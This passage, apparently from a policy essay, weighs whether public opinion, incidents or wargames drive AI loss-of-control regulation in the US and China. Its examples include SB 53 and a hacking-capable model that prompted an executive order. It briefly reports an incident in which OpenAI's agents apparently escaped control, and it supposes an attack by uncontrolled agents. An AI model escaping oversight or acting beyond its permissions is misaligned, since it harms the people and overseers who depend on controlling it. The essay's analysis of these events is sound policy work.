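The clearest American example of public pressure is the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against a ban on enforcing state AI laws. A poll for the Institute for Family Studies had found voters opposed to the ban by about three to one, and governors of both parties had objected to it. The ban would have stopped California from enforcing SB 53, which contains the only binding American duties that cover loss of control, so public opposition probably helped to preserve those duties.

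It did so more or less by accident. Much of the campaign against the ban was about children, artists and states' rights. When Trump later asked Congress to override state AI laws, he exempted child safety laws but not laws on catastrophic risk, which is good evidence that he thought voters would punish him for overriding only the former.

Public opinion also affects the industry's infrastructure. In November 2025, Georgia voters replaced two Republicans on the commission that regulates electricity after a campaign about rising bills, in which data centers were an issue. Local resistance of this kind could slow American AI more than any safety rule now in force. But the voters were complaining about the price of power, and a developer could satisfy them by building its own power station.

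The November 2026 congressional elections came after the summer's incidents, but the new members will not take their seats until January 2027, so any effect of the elections on federal law is still to come.

### Which of the three has the best evidence?

The case is strongest for incidents, if the term includes demonstrations of what a model can do. Claude Mythos appeared in April, a president who disliked AI rules signed an order within two months, and officials then decided which models it covered by testing their hacking ability. Both the timing and the content of the order suggest that Mythos prompted it. Public opinion arguably protected some state laws from Congress, but there is no comparable case for the games.

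But the demonstrations changed policy on hacking, and there is weaker evidence that incidents lead to rules on loss of control. The American measure that best fits the OpenAI escape is a voluntary accord. Officials can act on hacking more easily because they know who the enemy is. They can imagine a Chinese spy using Mythos much more readily than Mythos acting on its own.

The state laws don't fit any of the three explanations well. California passed SB 53 in 2025, before any of these incidents. Gavin Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice after vetoing the stricter SB 1047, and the law largely follows their June 2025 report, which recommended disclosure and incident reporting. China's first two safety frameworks, which also discussed loss of control, came from expert committees rather than in response to an emergency. Experts seem able to get this danger into official texts without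 an accident, though so far only in forms that let developers continue their work.

It may take a worse incident for the US government to go further. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on advanced AI to develop mainly through crises, because the government is unlikely to address such uncertain dangers in advance. Their own players suggest why relying on crises is risky. After an attack by uncontrolled agents, the first question would be whether China was behind it, and a wrong answer could lead to a war or a faster AI race. In the July case, OpenAI took about a month to publish a full account of what its own agents had done, even though there was no foreign suspect and it had its own records to work from.
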